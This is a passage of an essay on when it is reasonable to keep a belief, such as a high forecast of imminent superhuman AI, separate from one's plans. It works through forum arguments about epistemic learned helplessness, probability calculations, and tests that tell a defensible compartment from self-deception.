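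Consistency doesn't determine which belief the professor should change. *Buckets and memetic immune disorders*, a 2017 post, warns that someone who believes P and becomes convinced that P implies Q has to accept Q if he keeps believing P, even if P was a mistake from the start. But he can instead reject P if he has good reason to doubt Q. If the professor accepts that an imminent singularity would make his project pointless, but has good independent grounds for thinking it isn't pointless, he should lower his 70% estimate, though wanting to keep the grant doesn't count as such grounds.

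One critic of Muehlhauser defended compartments using the example of a man who believes he will go to heaven but takes penicillin when he gets pneumonia. The man survives because he keeps his belief separate from his medical decisions. The critic called Muehlhauser a case study in what happens when this protection fails, a man of goodwill who had redirected his life because of a paragraph of wishful thinking. The critic's main evidence against the paragraph was his claim that no human mind could build a machine with even a noteworthy fraction of human intelligence.

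That evidence looks weaker now. A reader who followed the critic's advice in 2011 would have shut out a belief that was much closer to the truth than his own. Muehlhauser deserves only limited credit, since a person can reach a good conclusion by hasty reasoning, but the example shows that a compartment shuts out true beliefs as well as false ones, so its value depends on how many of each people meet.

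Suppose someone hears ten persuasive arguments for changing her whole life, and one of them is right. She gains 5 units by acting on the right one and loses 2 by acting on each wrong one. If she acts on all ten, she loses 18 − 5 = 13 units overall, so she would do better to ignore them all. If she instead takes only a small step in response to each, gaining 1 unit when the argument is right and losing 0.1 when it is wrong, she comes out ahead by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 units. A general distrust of dramatic arguments is therefore a much better reason for refusing to quit a job than for refusing to spend a weekend looking into the question.

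### Being argued into anything

In *Reason as memetic immune disorder* (2009), Phil Goetz suggests why so many persuasive arguments would be wrong, starting with the example of religious converts. People who grow up with a religion learn which of its rules nobody expects them to follow, but new converts sometimes do what the text says. Goetz compares these unwritten exceptions to antibodies, which a culture develops against the dangerous ideas it lives with. The exceptions are often illogical, so someone who learns to reason strictly may throw them out while keeping the dangerous idea.

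A commenter pointed out that converts are zealous partly because only zealous people convert, which weakens the comparison. One of Goetz's own examples also undermines his argument. Americans long professed that all people are equal, but their blind spots were so large that they did not free slaves or let women vote. Those blind spots kept society stable by keeping people from acting on a true belief, which allowed an enormous injustice to continue.

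Goetz tentatively suggests taking extra care when departing from everyone around you, though he thinks most people already do this too much, and treating disgust at a conclusion as a warning. Neither suggestion helps the professor much. Many of his colleagues now give high probabilities to the singularity and hardly any have dropped their work, so he will depart from some of them whatever he does.

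Alexander (2019), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, describes reading pseudohistory, such as the books of Immanuel Velikovsky, who thought Venus had been a comet. Velikovsky seemed obviously correct to him, then the rebuttals did, and then the replies to the rebuttals. This cycle ended only when he read other cranks who were nearly as persuasive and noticed that their theories contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and should believe the professors.

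His reasoning is sound as probability theory. Say that one in fifty startling claims in some field is true, and that a reader would find the case for a true one convincing 90% of the time. If she would also be convinced by 80% of the false ones, then being convinced should raise her credence from 2% to only

0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.8) = 2.2%.

If she knows the field well enough that only 10% of false arguments would fool her, the same feeling of conviction should raise her confidence to 16%. Alexander trusts his own judgment on most subjects, but he thinks nearly everyone would almost always do better not to take ideas seriously. He calls the habit of ignoring clever arguments a useful "social safety valve", but he admits that only people without it can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

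When the essay first appeared in 2013, several readers thought Alexander was giving up too early. One had been confused about AI, so she read papers and textbooks and talked to friends who did AI research. She still didn't fully understand the subject, but she knew far more than if she had refused to look. She suggested starting with a scholarly paper and, if the claim still seemed interesting, asking experts. Someone else replied that he knew scientists with doctorates who sounded just as careful and believed that global warming was a hoax. Another reader argued that ordinary people already err towards ignoring arguments. Alexander answered that making them less stubborn would produce many new terrorists and homeopaths for each person who reasoned better.

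None of them had a way to measure that ratio. But the singularity resembles Velikovsky's comet less than it did when they were writing. In 2013 the case for it rested mostly on arguments like Good's. By late 2026 people could also point to METR's measurements and to proofs that a computer can check, neither of which depends on a writer's eloquence. The further claims, that the machines will make the professor's results worthless or will cause a disaster, still depend heavily on argument, so it is reasonable for him to trust them less.

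Deferring to experts doesn't justify ignoring the belief either. Alexander admires doctors who disregard exciting new studies until institutes review them. If the professor applied the same rule to AI, he would use something like the spring survey of experts, which implied roughly a 20% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2039. That is far below 70% within five years, but well above the zero implied by a timetable that never mentions AI.

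### Nobody can check everything

Full belief propagation is also impossible. A commenter on Sotala's post noted that checking whether a set of simple statements can all be true together is the Boolean satisfiability problem, which nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. With 300 yes-or-no beliefs there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide whether statements containing words like "all" and "some" are logically true, so the problem is unsolvable in general for such statements, not just harder as the commenter thought.

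People don't need to go through every combination, and software now solves many large satisfiability problems quickly, but nobody has a complete list of their own beliefs to check. Cherniak (1983) argued from the structure of human memory that philosophers need a theory of minimal rather than ideal rationality. On such a view, a rational person draws some of the useful conclusions from her beliefs and isn't irrational for missing the rest. Sotala adds that someone who can't tell which rules carry over from one field to another is fairly safe keeping a separate set for each.

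This defence is a good reply to Newsome's word "completely", but it doesn't help the professor much. He only has to compare one forecast with one timetable, which takes an afternoon, and he can leave the forecast unconnected to his views on medieval history. Another commenter on Sotala's post asked whether there was a quick way to rank beliefs by how much they affect the rest, so that people could check the most influential ones first. Belief in a 70% chance of superhuman AI within five years would rank near the top for anyone making a ten-year plan.

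### Attention and health

Newsome himself warned that taking certain ideas seriously isn't always good for a person's mental health, and that sometimes moving on is best. The forum accounts support his warning. At least one person lost months of sleep over short timelines, and another burned out and stopped working. A researcher who can't concentrate will struggle to contribute to either chemistry or AI safety.

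Even someone who stays well can spend too much time on the subject. If the professor reads about AI for an hour on each of 230 working days, he uses 29 eight-hour days a year. If he instead sets aside one day each quarter, he uses four and saves 25. He will learn of an important change about six weeks late on average, but that seldom matters for a laboratory that plans in years.

Some people think a person should go further and believe whatever helps. In the discussion of Salamon's essay, one commenter gave the example of a golfer who pictures every shot as a hole in one and plays better for it, as long as he doesn't dwell on the odds. Salamon replied that aiming at something is different from predicting it. The golfer can aim at the hole with full concentration and still refuse to bet money on the shot. Another commenter asked what the golfer should do if the hole was behind a lake too wide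 to hit across. The golfer needs an accurate estimate when he chooses the shot, but not while he is swinging.

The professor can do the same. He has no reason to think about extinction while he is in the laboratory, and he will probably do better work if he doesn't. But he needs to consider the 70% forecast when he chooses a project or takes on a student. Protecting his health is a good reason to limit how often he thinks about extinction, but not to leave the forecast out of those decisions.

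### Would the same defence excuse any comfortable error?

A smoker in 1955 who read that cigarettes cause lung cancer could say that alarming health claims are often wrong and that he isn't qualified to judge the statistics. He could add that nobody can follow up the consequences of everything they read, and that worrying is bad for him. All of this would be true, and he would go on smoking. If these reasons justify the professor's compartment, they seem to justify the smoker's too.

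These reasons don't justify what the smoker does, because each supports something narrower. If he distrusts the statistics, he should believe the claim less strongly, not believe it fully and ignore it. Limited time excuses him from tracing remote consequences, but his own risk of lung cancer follows directly from the claim. The harm of worrying is a reason to think the matter through once and then stop.

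The professor should handle his distrust in the same way. Suppose he thinks there is only one chance in four that the reasoning behind his forecast is sound, and that without it he would say 5%. His overall credence is then

0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 5% = 21%.

He should tell people 21%, perhaps adding that the argument taken on its own terms leads to 70%. He should also use 21% when he plans. At that probability, it is still worth giving up about 4% of the grant for the right to redirect the rest if the machines arrive. If he announces 70% but plans as if it were zero, he can't attribute either figure to caution.

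Salamon gives a similar answer in *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy* (2010). She accepts that abstract reasoning often leads people astray. Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed people with letter bombs, held beliefs that she considers no crazier than average, but he was unusually prone to act on them. A commenter thought that her examples, which also include religious wars, show the danger of ideals more than the danger of reasoning. Her remedy applies in either case. She compares one's own theorising to a friend who is often wrong, whom we don't need to silence if we know from his record how far to trust him.

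She therefore recommends checking a prediction method's track record, searching for errors as hard as if the theory were someone else's and one's life depended on it, and building alternatives into every plan. She also suggests asking what most people would do in the same position and doing that if it looks like the better bet. A person who follows this advice may behave much like someone who keeps the belief in a separate compartment, but will know why and will notice when the reasons change.

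### Telling a defensible compartment from evasion

A good policy and self-deception can look alike, even to the person who has them. Three tests seem useful for telling them apart: whether she would endorse the arrangement with all the relevant facts in mind, whether she has written down a sign that would end it and a date for reviewing it, and whether she is taking easy, reversible steps in the meantime. The chemist is a good test case because she has already worked out what she would gain and lose by switching.

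To apply the first test, she writes her forecast, her project and her alternatives on one sheet of paper. By her earlier figures, she should switch to AI safety if her probability of a singularity within ten years is above 71%. If she thinks the chance is the same every year, her probability is 84%, so she should switch and can't endorse keeping the forecast out of the decision. If she thinks present methods will either succeed within five years or stall for decades, it is 60%, so she should stay, and she can put the subject out of her mind for months without hiding anything from herself. If she finds the two views equally plausible, her probability is 72%, and switching is worth almost nothing (7 × 0.72 − 5 = 0.04 units).

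In that case she has a real reason to carry on for now, because she may soon know more. She could decide to watch for whether an AI system takes a new catalyst from idea to tested sample, with no chemist involved, by the end of 2027. Suppose she thinks this has an 80% chance of happening if the singularity will come within her ten years and a 40% chance otherwise. Her credence should then rise to 84% if it happens and fall to 46% if it doesn't, in which case she should stay.

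Her probability of seeing the sign is 0.72 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.4 = 69%. If the sign appears, switching would be worth 0.86 units, so waiting and switching only if she sees it is worth 0.69 × 0.86 = 0.59 units. Switching at once is worth 0.04 units. She should therefore wait, unless a year's delay would lose her more than about half a unit. It will lose her something, since safety work may count for more if she does it early.

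The sign has to be specific enough for somebody else to judge. Aaronson complained in September that people deny having accepted the warning signs that have now appeared, and the chemist can guard against this by giving a colleague a dated description of her sign. The sign also has to come early enough to be useful, since waiting until society has changed beyond recognition would in effect mean never reconsidering.

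She also needs a review date, because the absence of a sign is evidence too, and no event will remind her to consider it. A scheduled review also helps her notice developments she didn't think of. METR's findings in November overturned forecasts that were less than three months old, so she might take a quick look every quarter and redo the whole calculation once a year.

The third test is the hardest to pass by accident. The chemist could keep her project and still ask her university about unpaid leave, spend a few days finding out what a chemist could do in AI safety, warn new students about her forecast, and arrange the catalyst work so that the first useful results come by 2028. If this preparation halves her switching cost from 1 unit to 0.5, her threshold falls from 71% to 4.5/7, or 64%. She may then decide to move sooner, so someone looking for an excuse to stay would rather not prepare.

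Reversible steps also protect people who are inclined to do too much. Charles Laughead had a clear sign and an exact date, 21 December 1954, but by then he had left himself no way to return to his former life, so the date was of little use to him.

A determined person can cheat on all of these tests. She can choose a sign she knows won't appear, or decide in private that she endorses her own arrangement. Showing the sheet of paper to someone who thinks she is wrong would help, such as a friend who has left chemistry for AI safety or a colleague who thinks the singularity is nonsense. The professor could do this too. If he has deliberately kept the forecast from affecting his laboratory work, he should be able to say what would change his mind and when he last checked for it.
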